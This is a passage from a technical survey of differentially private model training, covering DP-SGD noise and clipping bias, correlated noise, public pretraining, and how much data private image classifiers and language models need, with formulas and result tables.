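With ten times as many records, an engineer can keep the number of steps and cut the noise to a tenth, or keep the noise and take a hundred times as many steps. A bound on the progress of DP-SGD suggests doing some of each. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, show that at some point in training the squared length of the gradient is, on average, at most

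4F/(ηT) + 2Lη·dσ̄²,

plus terms for batch sampling and clipping. Here η is the learning rate, F is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and L measures how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. Substituting the formula for σ̄ turns the noise term into LηT·d/(ρN²). Both terms now depend on η and T only through their product, which is roughly how far the parameters can travel. Travelling further brings them closer to the bottom of the valley but accumulates more noise. The best product is 2N√(Fρ/(Ld)), and the bound is then

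4·√(FLd/ρ)/N.

Ten times the data therefore allows ten times the travel and makes the bound ten times smaller. The theorem caps the learning rate at about 1/(4L). Once the learning rate reaches that cap, the extra travel has to come from taking ten times as many steps, with about a third as much noise at each step. The bound depends on √d/N in the same way as the privacy term for convex training loss.

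But a small gradient does not guarantee a useful model. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (Gu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network whose parameters switch off every unit, which makes its gradient exactly zero and its predictions worthless.

Both ways of using extra data take more computation. If the dataset grows from 50,000 to 5 million records while the number of steps stays at 1,000 and the batch stays at 4,600, the sampling rate falls by a factor of 100. The formula would then allow σ to fall from 2 to 0.02, but the privacy wall prevents this. At σ = 0.5 the noise length is about 0.11, which is 25 times the full-batch value in the table. The run also processes only 4.6 million examples in total, so many of the new records never enter a batch. McKenna and colleagues calculate the noise-batch ratio for 16,000 steps over a wide range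 of settings, and they also find that at a fixed batch size, more data or a larger ε reduces noise by diminishing and eventually negligible amounts, while raising the batch size together with either one keeps reducing it.

The batch size matters less if the engineer fixes the number of passes over the data, so that doubling the batch halves the number of steps. According to the 2020 paper *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, which includes experiments on this point, σ must then grow as the square root of the batch size. If the learning rate doubles too, one large step moves the parameters about as far as two small ones and adds the same total noise. Larger batches therefore have a large benefit when compared at a fixed number of steps, but little when compared at a fixed number of passes.

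### Clipping bias

As with the cap on incomes, the error from clipping does not shrink as N grows unless the clipping length changes too. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example with one parameter, x, and three records whose values are −3, −3 and 9. The loss for a record with value a is (x − a)²/2, so the best x is the mean, 1. At x = 1 the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping at length 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3 instead of zero, so training lowers x. It settles at −2.5, where the two low records have gradients of 0.5 each, which balance the high record's clipped gradient of −1. Training would settle at the same point with a million copies of each record.

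In another of their examples, the records are −3 and 3. With clipping at 1, the average clipped gradient is zero everywhere between −2 and 2, so training can stop anywhere in that range even though the best x is 0.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) bounds the error that clipping can cause. Let s be the typical distance between one record's gradient and the average gradient, and let C be the clipping threshold. The paper proves that clipped training always reaches a point where the true gradient's length is of order min(s, s²/C), and that on some problems it gets no further, no matter how small the steps are. If all records have the same gradient, s is zero, and clipping only slows the early part of training.

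Because of the s²/C in this bound, the bias vanishes if the clipping length C grows with the dataset. The noise also grows in proportion to C, with length C·√(dT/(2ρ))/N, or about 21,800·C/N in the earlier example. Bias and noise are equal when C = s·√(N/21,800), which is 1.5s at 50,000 records and 15s at 5 million. With C set this way, both errors fall as 1/√N, from about 0.66s to 0.066s. This calculation is rough because noise partly averages out over many steps and bias does not, which favours a larger C.

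In practice, engineers usually choose a small clipping length. McKenna and colleagues clip at 1 and check that this shortens most gradients. Sander and colleagues also use 1 and see no improvement from other values. The models train well, even though the worst-case theory implies that such a small clipping length should leave a large bias.

Chen and colleagues explain this by symmetry. Suppose that for every record whose gradient deviates from the true gradient in one direction, another record's gradient deviates equally in the opposite direction. After clipping, the two gradients still add up to a vector that points along the true gradient, so training moves toward lower loss even if clipping shortens almost every gradient. To test whether real gradients are symmetric, they trained on two datasets and projected the gradients onto random planes. The projected gradients were asymmetric at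 the start of training but soon became roughly symmetric.

Their guarantee weakens when clipping is severe, because it multiplies the progress of each step by the probability that a record's deviation is shorter than a quarter of C. If C is so small that hardly any record meets this condition, the guaranteed progress is close to zero. *Automatic Clipping* (2022), which rescales all gradients to about the same length, also needs a symmetry assumption to prove that the true gradient shrinks to zero.

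Symmetry may also fail late in training. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) compares the average clipped gradient with the true average on two tables of personal data, on student dropout and adult incomes. As training converged, the clipped average shrank while its distance from the true average grew, so the model settled away from the real optimum. The bias is therefore measurable on small tabular problems, although a shifted optimum need not reduce accuracy much.

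Several methods try to reduce the bias:

- Chen and colleagues add some noise to each gradient before clipping, which makes the scatter more symmetric for any dataset but increases the variance.
- Adaptive clipping sets C at a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) shows that with a fixed quantile the bias remains at any step size. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reduces it by changing the quantile and the step size on a schedule.
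- *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026) builds on earlier work that averages gradients before clipping them. By Koloskova and colleagues' bound this should help, since averaging lowers s.
- Xu and colleagues clip less strictly in directions where gradients are usually large. They learn these directions from the noisy gradients that the algorithm has already released, so the method uses no extra privacy budget.

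Xu and colleagues test the last method on nine image and text datasets at ε between 2 and 8, which gives some idea of how much accuracy a better clipping rule can recover. It beats ordinary DP-SGD on all nine, by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNette, 0.5 on the question-answering task QNLI, and less than 0.3 on the other seven. Several of these gains are within the variation between runs. Either clipping bias causes only a small part of the accuracy loss on these tasks, or this method removes only a small part of the bias.

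### Smaller models and shorter training

The length of the noise vector is √(dT/(2ρ))/N, so an engineer can reduce the noise by using fewer parameters (d) or fewer steps (T). Both choices reduce accuracy even if the noise does little harm, because a network with a tenth of the parameters may be unable to represent the best solution, and a run that stops early may not reach it. McKenna and colleagues find that the best private language models are typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private ones trained with the same amount of computation.

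For a fixed model and a fixed number of steps, this problem disappears as the dataset grows, because the noise becomes negligible. But developers with ten times the data usually train a larger non-private model for longer. If d and T both grow in proportion to N, the noise length √(dT/(2ρ))/N stays the same, unless the private model is kept smaller or trained for fewer steps. If only d grows in proportion to N and T stays fixed, the noise length still falls as 1/√N.

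### Tighter accounting

Better privacy accounting reduces the number of records needed without changing the training. In the example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the best general theorem available in 2016 gave ε ≈ 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' accountant gave 1.26 for the same run. At small ε, the noise required is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so guaranteeing ε = 1.26 under the older theorem would have required roughly seven times as much noise, and about seven times as many records to offset it.

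Ordinary DP-SGD has far less room for improvement. The table's example uses a slightly loose conversion from ρ to ε. An exact calculation for full batches allows about 13% less noise at ε = 8, so the same noise-batch ratio requires about 13% fewer records.

Methods for calculating privacy loss are still improving for training that combines random batches with correlated noise. The previous method estimates the loss by simulation, and proving a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁸ this way takes 100,000 times as much computation as with δ = 10⁻³. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) replaces the simulation with a direct calculation. The reduction in computation matters most for large datasets, where private training works best and δ needs to be small.

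### Noise that cancels across steps

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step. Correlated noise instead lets later steps cancel part of the noise from earlier ones. In the simplest version, which Kalinin and colleagues study, each step subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise. If z₁, z₂, … are the independent draws, the total noise after T steps is

(1 − λ)(z₁ + … + z_T) + λz_T,

so for long runs the accumulated noise shrinks by a factor of about 1 − λ.

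The draws themselves must be larger to keep the same guarantee. An attacker can combine the released gradients to undo the subtraction. This leaves independent noise, but each record's gradient then appears in its own step at full strength, in the next step at strength λ, then λ², and so on. For a record that takes part once, the combined length of these traces is 1/√(1 − λ²), and the noise has to grow by that factor. The net effect on the accumulated noise is

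(1 − λ)/√(1 − λ²) = √((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)),

which is 0.58 at λ = 0.5 and 0.23 at λ = 0.9. This ignores the savings from random batches, which favour smaller values of λ.

With full batches, the benefit disappears. Every record takes part in every step, so its traces add up to a strength of 1/(1 − λ), and the extra noise exactly offsets the cancellation. Kalinin and colleagues prove that λ = 0 is best here, and that no correlation pattern can reduce the error, averaged over all the intermediate models, by more than about 6%. Correlated noise therefore does little to lower the full-batch limit √(T/(2ρ))/N. It brings training with smaller batches closer to that limit, which reduces the number of records needed when computing power is the constraint.

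In experiments on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and ten passes over the data, the method was more accurate than DP-SGD at every privacy budget tested, down to ε = 0.25. Earlier methods often had to store many past noise vectors, each as large as the model. This method regenerates the previous vector from the random number generator, which added less than 2% to the running time for larger models.

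Noise in one step also changes where the algorithm computes the next gradient, and how much this matters depends on the curvature of the loss. Gu and colleagues estimate the curvature from unlabeled public data and use it to choose better correlations. The table gives their test accuracy for fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The non-private accuracy was 83.7%.

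| ε | DP-SGD | Earlier correlated noise | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.2% | 50.7% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 63.8% | 69.6% | 73.4% |

With the earlier form of correlated noise, a model trained at ε = 5 is as accurate as one trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8. By the noise-batch formula, DP-SGD would need about 1.5 times as many records at ε = 5 to have the same noise as at ε = 8, so on this task correlated noise helps roughly as much as giving DP-SGD 50% more data.

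However, the baseline in this comparison is weak. Xu and colleagues report 80.4% for ordinary DP-SGD on the same task with RoBERTa-base at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 7 percentage points above the best private result in the table. The two groups trained their models differently, and on this task the training setup made a larger difference than correlating the noise.

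## Image classifiers and public pretraining

Few studies of private image classifiers vary the number of training images. Most use one dataset, usually the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set, and vary ε. Their results are still relevant to sample size, because the noise-batch ratio √(T/(2ρ))/N depends on both the privacy budget and the dataset size. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and a fixed number of steps, lowering ε from 8 to 1 raises this ratio about as much as discarding six of every seven images.

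### Enlarging the private dataset

In 2020, private neural networks were less accurate on CIFAR-10 than much simpler models. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh used fixed filters that respond to edges and textures to turn each picture into 15,552 numbers, then trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. The filters use none of the privacy budget because they process each picture separately and learn nothing from the data. At ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the linear classifier reached 67.0% accuracy, while a private network that learned its own features from the pixels reached 59.2%. Without privacy, good networks exceed 95% and the linear classifier reaches about 71%.

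The number of parameters does not seem to explain why the network was less accurate than the linear classifier, although the length of the noise vector grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. When Tramèr and Boneh shrank the network from 551,000 parameters to 168,000, close to the linear classifier's 155,000, its accuracy barely changed. On two datasets of small greyscale images, the linear classifier was more accurate even though it had more parameters than the network.

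The end-to-end network does worse than the linear classifier under differential privacy because it learns too slowly. Each model was trained with and without noise at two learning rates, with gradients clipped in every case. At the higher rate, which suits training without noise, the noise ruined accuracy. At a rate about ten times lower, training went almost equally well with and without noise, because the noise averages out over many small steps. The linear classifier learns quickly even with small steps, but the end-to-end network uses up the privacy budget before it has learned good features.

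More images allow more training steps at the same noise level and ε. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 web images to CIFAR-10 and trained on sets of 10,000 to 550,000 images at ε = 3. The end-to-end network needed about ten times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains to outperform the fixed features. The labels of the added images came from a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the actual privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than stated.

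Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2022), in *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection*, fixed the accuracy instead and looked for the sample size needed to reach it. They trained two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, stopped each run at 85% validation accuracy and recorded the ε it had used. At ε = 1, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units needed 13,574 images. One with three hidden layers of 2,048, 256 and 64 units needed 19,145, only 41% more, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. From about half a million images upwards, the two networks needed the same ε.

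For the smaller network, Bao and colleagues fitted the curve

ε = ln(α + β/n), with α = 1.1 and β = 8,922.

If α were 1, ε would fall like 1/n in large datasets, as the noise formula predicts for a fixed batch size and number of steps. However, the printed constants do not fit the paper's own example, because they give ε = 1 at about 5,500 images rather than 13,574. They also imply that ε stays above ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 however many images there are, and nothing in the noise formula supports such a limit.

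The large datasets in this study are also less informative than their size suggests. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and the larger sets are samples of those images drawn with replacement. A set of a million records contains each image about 17 times on average, so the privacy guarantee for one original image is far weaker than the guarantee for one record. The 85% accuracy target is easy to reach, since small networks of this kind reach 96% without privacy.

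### Training from scratch on a fixed dataset

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, closed much of the gap on CIFAR-10 without adding a single image. They began with a 40-layer network that reached 50.8% at ε = 8 and made five changes in turn:

- They normalised the network's internal values within each image, which added 15.5 percentage points. The usual method normalises across a batch, and DP-SGD rules it out because one record would then affect the gradients of others.
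- A batch of 4,096 in place of 256 added 3.7 points.
- Rescaling the weights of each convolutional layer added 1.2 points.
- For each image they averaged the gradients of 16 shifted or mirrored copies before clipping, which added 7.2 points. The copies count as one record, so they cost no extra privacy.
- Averaging the parameters over the course of training added 1.3 points.

With these changes, larger batches and more copies, the network reached 81.4% on the test set. At ε = 3 it reached 70.7%, slightly above the 69.3% of the best model on fixed features. An end-to-end network could now beat fixed features with 50,000 images, down from about 500,000 two years earlier. An estimate of the samples needed with one training method can therefore be far too high for a better method. The 40-layer network also beat a 16-layer one at every ε from 2 upwards, which supports the view that slow learning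 matters more than parameter count.

The table compares private networks trained from scratch with the same kind of network trained on the same images without privacy.

| Training images | Network and year | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 40 layers, 2022 | 56.4% | 81.4% | above 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 16 layers, with curvature from 500 public images, 2026 | 60.8% | 81.1% | above 94% |
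| ImageNet, 1.27 million | 50 layers, 2022 | – | 32.4% | about 76% |
| ImageNet, 1.27 million | 50 layers, better tuned, 2022 | – | 39.2% | about 76% |

ImageNet has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, but its accuracy gap is more than twice as wide. Its images are spread over 1,000 classes, which leaves about 1,270 per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and the harder task needs more training steps. Computing power also limited these results. Sander and colleagues report that reproducing the 32.4% run took four days on 32 GPUs, compared with a few hours for ordinary training. Most of their improvement came from testing settings in small runs with batches of 128, keeping the ratio of noise to batch size the same, and then doing one large run with the best settings.

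Sander and colleagues also find that doubling the dataset halves ε and improves accuracy. By their formula, doubling the dataset with the batch size, noise and number of steps unchanged lowers ε from 8 to about 3.8 at δ = 8·10⁻⁷. By the same formula, the 39.2% run would need about nine million images to reach ε = 1 with the same noise, and the 81.4% run on CIFAR-10 would need about 355,000.

Progress since 2022 has been larger at small ε than at ε = 8. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescales the gradients so that training takes smaller steps in directions where the loss curves steeply and larger steps where it is flat. It estimates the curvature from 500 public images, which uses none of the privacy budget, then clips the rescaled gradients and adds noise. This raises CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.2% to 60.8% at ε = 1, and from 80.4% to 81.1%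 at ε = 8.

The improvement comes from needing fewer steps. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues reached 89.4% accuracy in 340 steps at ε = 6, slightly better than the two rival methods did in 3,400. Cutting the number of steps tenfold lowers the noise per step as much as training on 3.2 times as many images would.

Smaller networks have a similar gap. Gu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that reached 73.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without privacy. With their correlated noise, it reached 49.8% at ε = 1 and 58.1% at ε = 5.

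*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This is more than 22 points above the other results at that privacy budget and higher than the 2022 network reaches at ε = 8. If other groups reproduce it under the same guarantee, the estimate above of 355,000 images is much too high. The result is still about 12 points below a good non-private network.

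Most of these ε values are somewhat too low because De et al. and Tramèr and Boneh tuned their hyperparameters by training repeatedly on the private data and did not include the privacy loss from those runs.

### Why public pretraining reduces the number of private images

Public pretraining helps far more than any of these changes to private training. An engineer trains a network in the ordinary way on images that need no protection, then fine-tunes all or some of its weights on the private images with DP-SGD. When De and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8, with the same 50,000 private images. With ImageNet as the private dataset, a network pretrained on four billion labelled images from an internal Google collection reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy.

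Part of the benefit comes from better features. Tramèr and Boneh replaced their fixed filters with features from a network trained only on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, then trained a private linear classifier on them. It reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, against 95% without privacy. With features from a weaker public network, accuracy was 80.0% with privacy and 84% without. Training the linear classifier is a convex problem with few parameters, so the earlier theory applies. For example, a last layer with 2,048 features and ten classes has about 20,000 weights. Ignoring constants, the threshold d·ln(1/δ)/ε² at ε = 2 is about 59,000 images, so CIFAR-10 is roughly large enough to keep the privacy error no larger than the sampling error.

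Good features also shorten training, which leaves more of the privacy budget for each remaining step. A pretrained network also starts closer to a good solution. In the bound on DP-SGD's progress, 4√(FLd/ρ)/N, F is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If pretraining cuts F by a factor of 100, a tenth as many private images give the same bound.

Ganesh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* that the starting point matters for another reason. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and training has to reach a good one before descending to its bottom. Noise makes it hard to reach a good valley but does much less harm inside one, where optimization is easier. Pretraining on public data can bring the model to a good valley even if that data differs somewhat from the private data, and training on the private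 data can then bring it to the bottom. Ganesh and colleagues construct problems in which private training provably fails without a public start and succeeds with one. Real networks may not resemble these problems, but the explanation fits the experiments with low and high learning rates.

The ImageNet experiment used four billion public images, about 3,000 times the number of private ones. Pretraining on a small public set helps little. In Li and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on the same 500 images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 only from 58.2% to 58.7%.

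### A few images per class

Hospitals and phone users often have only a few labelled images. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, measured how many images per class a differentially private model needs to match a non-private model trained on 5 or 10 images per class. They took two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN.

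To match the non-private model, the private model needed about 4 to 8 times as many images at ε = 8 and about 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. The multiple rose more and more steeply as ε fell. For example, a ten-class task that takes ten images per class without privacy, or 100 in total, would take 400 to 800 images at ε = 8 and 2,000 to 3,500 at ε = 1. From the noise formula alone, the requirement at ε = 1 would be about seven times that at ε = 8, but the measured ratio is between four and five.

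At ε = 1, models that updated only the last layer needed 20 times as many images to match their non-private counterparts, and models that updated every weight needed 35 times as many. The second group had at least a hundred times as many trainable parameters, so if the requirement grew with the square root of the parameter count, it would have been at least ten times as large. Here, too, parameter count matters less than the worst-case theory suggests. Tobaben and colleagues got their best overall results by training the last layer together with a small set of scaling factors inside the network, which for one of the two networks amounts to fewer than 12,000 of its 23.5 million parameters.

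A meaningful privacy guarantee would probably require larger multiples, because the study sets δ to one divided by the number of images, which is 1% for 100 images. A smaller δ requires more noise and therefore more images.

How much pretraining helps depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble the pretraining images, 100 images per class (2% of the dataset) were enough for more than 90% accuracy at ε = 1. On SVHN, the same number of images at ε = 2 gave just over 20% accuracy, barely better than always guessing the most common digit. Even with 500 images per class, the private model was much less accurate than the non-private one. Tobaben and colleagues measure this difficulty by comparing the accuracy of two non-private models, one that retrains every weight and one that retrains only the last layer. When the difference is large, the pretrained features do not suit the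 task and the model has to learn new ones from the private data.

### Medical images

Chest X-rays look very different from web photographs. In 2025 Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on ChestX-ray14, about 112,000 X-rays labelled with 14 conditions, training only small matrices added to the network's weights. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. Without privacy the model scored about 74%. At ε = 8, ordinary DP-SGD scored 59.2% and their best correlated-noise method scored 64.5%. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, every method was close to guessing.

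The X-ray collection is about twice the size of CIFAR-10, but the private model is much further from being useful. The mismatch with the pretraining images and the difficulty of the task probably both contribute. The private baselines may also be weak, as they were in the same paper's language experiment, where another group got far better results from ordinary DP-SGD. Better training might narrow the gap without data from more patients. Still, the result suggests that CIFAR-10 figures are a poor guide for planning a hospital project.

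### What theory allows from public data

Suppose that some of the records need no protection and come from the same population as the rest. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, prove how much these can help. Let n be the total number of records, n_pub the number of public ones and d the dimension. The privacy guarantee covers only the private records but must hold whatever the public ones contain. For the mean of vectors of length at most 1, the best possible squared error in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

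min{ 1/n_pub , 1/n + d/(n²ε²) }.

For convex models the best excess risk has the same form:

min{ 1/√n_pub , 1/√n + √d/(nε) }.

An analyst can reach these limits by either training on the public records alone or treating all the records as private. No other way of combining public and private records can beat the better of these two strategies by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Training on the public data alone is better when the number of public records, n_pub, exceeds n²ε²/d. With 100,000 records, a million parameters and ε = 1, that threshold is 10,000 public records. With 1,000 parameters it would be ten million, more than the whole dataset. Once n exceeds d/ε², public records cannot improve the rate, because the privacy error is already smaller than the sampling error.

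Constant factors can still be worth having. Lowy and colleagues give private and public records different weights in the average and add noise only in proportion to the private weight. For data like the earlier yes/no answers, the best weights lead to a simple exchange rate, in which n_priv private records are worth

n_priv² / (n_priv + 2d/ρ)

public ones. The term 2d/ρ is the ceiling on extra samples from the section on many parameters, about 114,500 for 1,000 questions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At that setting, 10,000 private records are worth about 800 public ones, 100,000 are worth 46,600, and a million are worth 897,000. A private record is therefore worth little in a small dataset and almost as much as a public one in a large dataset. In experiments on CIFAR-10, methods built on this idea reduced the test error of logistic regression by 8–9% compared with the crude strategies.

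These gains are modest compared with the ImageNet results, where public data raised private accuracy from 39% to 87%. One reason is that the theorems about new data concern averages and convex models with fixed features, for which public records only supply more of the same information. Pretraining on images finds the features themselves, which is the part of the problem that private training handles worst. The lower bounds also describe the hardest possible population, while photographs have a great deal of structure that transfers from one collection to another.

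### Whether "public" data is public

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, question the use of public pretraining, mainly because data on the open web can still raise privacy concerns. People upload pictures of others without asking, and those who post their own rarely expect a company to train on them. Pretraining uses no noise, so the network can memorise such pictures, and the guarantee on the fine-tuning data does not cover the people in them. If a company then describes the finished model as differentially private, users may believe that it protects everyone whose data was used, and the term loses its value.

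Defenders can correctly reply that a patient whose X-ray is in the private set has the full (ε, δ) protection for that X-ray, whatever data the network was pretrained on. But the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, so a careful description of the model would have to name both datasets. Engineers can also choose public data more carefully. Lowy and colleagues list data from volunteers, data that people have sold, records released through legal proceedings, and synthetic data. Synthetic data only helps if the generator was not itself trained on scraped pictures.

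Some methods need so little public data that someone could check the rights to every image. Li and colleagues find that 50 public images work nearly as well as 5,000 for estimating curvature on a dataset of faces. However, such methods add only a few percentage points of accuracy, while pretraining on web images adds dozens. Researchers can also avoid public data, as Sander and colleagues do, or run the pretraining itself with DP-SGD. According to the noise formula, private pretraining would benefit from the size of web collections, but training on ImageNet took four days on 32 GPUs, and a dataset a thousand times larger would need far more compute.

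Tramèr and his co-authors also point out, as Tobaben and colleagues note, that private fine-tuning studies rely heavily on datasets that overlap with the pretraining data. For example, most CIFAR-10 classes are animals and vehicles that also appear in ImageNet. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on sensitive data such as medical scans, and the SVHN and X-ray results support this concern. Two of the critics, Tramèr and Kamath, have since helped to build a broader benchmark, which Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. It covers training with and without additional data, convex models, and very different kinds of datasets, and it has a public leaderboard.

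Their remaining objection is that the largest pretrained models gain the most but are too large for people to run on their own devices. Users would have to send their private data to a company's servers to get a prediction, and could lose more privacy that way than the training protects. The objection applies less to the smaller networks in the few-shot study, since a model with 23.5 million weights runs on an ordinary phone.

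## Language models

Web text is the largest source of training data, so private training from scratch has its best chance of matching non-private accuracy with language models. Private pretraining also protects the people whose text is in the pretraining data, whom a guarantee on only the fine-tuning data leaves out. But the non-private accuracy to match also rises with more data, because developers with more text usually train a larger model.

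McKenna and colleagues tried to predict how well a private language model can perform with a given amount of data, privacy and computing power. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. Each record was a sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the privacy guarantee assumes one sequence per person. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A loss of 2.3 is about the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens, since e^2.3 ≈ 10.

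### Predicting the loss

Training a model for every combination of dataset size, ε and batch size would have taken far too much compute, so McKenna and colleagues assumed that all three affect the loss only through the noise-batch ratio σ̄. They trained models at 18 values of σ̄, halving it each time from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), and also without noise. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences and lasted up to 128,000 steps.

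They then smoothed the loss curves so that loss always fell with more steps and rose with more noise. To extend a curve beyond its last step, they fitted L = E + A/T^α, where L is the loss, T is the number of steps, and E, A and α are constants for that curve. Interpolating between the runs gives a predicted loss for any model size M, number of steps T and noise-batch ratio σ̄.

A training run takes about 6·M·B·S·T arithmetic operations, where B is the batch size and S the length of a sequence. McKenna and colleagues list the combinations of M, B and T that use up a given computing budget. A privacy accountant computes the σ̄ that each combination needs for N sequences at the chosen ε, with δ = 10⁻⁸, and the fitted function predicts the loss. The best combination has the lowest predicted loss.

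The assumption about σ̄ is only roughly right. With the smallest model at σ̄ = 2⁻¹⁵, larger batches should have given the same or a slightly lower final loss, but the loss rose from 3.59 with batches of 128 to 3.97 with 512 and 4.06 with 8,192. McKenna and colleagues ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause. Since real private training needs batches far larger than 1,024, the predictions may be slightly optimistic.

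These estimates may also be optimistic because none of the actual runs repeated any text. For 100 million sequences at ε = 1, the recommended setup takes 58,000 steps with 220,000 sequences each, which is about 130 passes over the data. McKenna and colleagues therefore suggest treating N as the number of people, each of whom supplies plenty of different text.

### What more data achieves

The table gives the predicted loss once more computing power no longer helps much.

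| Sequences (N) | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

At ε = 1, a model trained on 100,000 sequences is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely tokens. With a billion sequences, that number falls to about four. The loss falls fastest between one million and ten million sequences. With less data, the noise added for privacy hides nearly all of the training signal, and with much more data it has little effect.

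Ten times the data has almost exactly the same effect as raising ε from 4 to 64. For example, the loss is 1.66 both with 10 million sequences at ε = 64 and with 100 million at ε = 4. This is because, by the noise formula, raising ε from 4 to 64 at δ = 10⁻⁸ cuts the noise by a factor of about 11.

The loss levels off near 1.2, which suggests that at a billion sequences and ε of 4 or more, the noise barely raises the loss of a model with 330 million parameters. But every loss of 1.66 or less in the table comes from a model of that size, and a larger model might have reached a lower loss.

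### Smaller models and more computing power

A non-private model keeps improving as its developers use more computing power, but a private one stops improving at a point that depends on N and ε. With 100 million sequences at ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues find little improvement beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters. An appendix to the paper gives 5.2·10²¹ operations and 130 million parameters, probably because the curve flattens gradually and the two estimates use different cut-offs. The estimates of model size are close, so that limit is more certain than the limit on computing power.

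The usual rule for non-private language models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with M parameters then takes 6·M·20M = 120M² operations, so 10²² operations are enough for a model with about 9 billion parameters. With the same number of operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters and trains on more than 100,000 tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, which makes the private model 10 to 50 times smaller than the non-private one. The extra tokens go into large batches, which lower the noise.

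At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, the best number of tokens per parameter is still closer to the best number at ε = 1 than to the best number without privacy. Even a little noise per batch matters in a large model. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a noise multiplier of only 0.1, which corresponded to ε = 1,311. With that multiplier, a batch of 1,024 and 110 million parameters, the noise on the average gradient has a length of about 1, as long as a single clipped gradient. Large batches remain necessary, and they use computing power that could otherwise train a larger model.

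An engineer who copies a non-private setup will overestimate how much data private training needs. McKenna and colleagues compared three ways of using 10¹⁹ operations to train on 10 million sequences. The one closest to non-private practice, a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, performed very badly at most privacy budgets. Their best setup matched the best of the three with a fifth of the operations.

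One suggestion for training a differentially private model with a billion parameters is to use data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Without privacy, two billion examples are enough for a model with about 20 billion parameters.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, by Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), offers a reason why noise hurts large models in particular. The gradient for one layer is a matrix whose strength is mostly concentrated in a few directions. Gaussian noise spreads over all directions, and its size in the direction where it is largest grows like √n, where n is the layer's width. If engineers lower the learning rate to keep the whole update at a stable size, the useful part of the update shrinks like 1/√n.

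This effect is milder than one would expect from the length of the noise vector. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many parameters, so the noise vector is four times as long, but by Wang and colleagues' measure the useful share of the update only halves. Doubling the data would make up for that if the number of steps stayed the same. Their analysis assumes that noise dominates the gradient and that the network grows only in width.

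### VaultGemma

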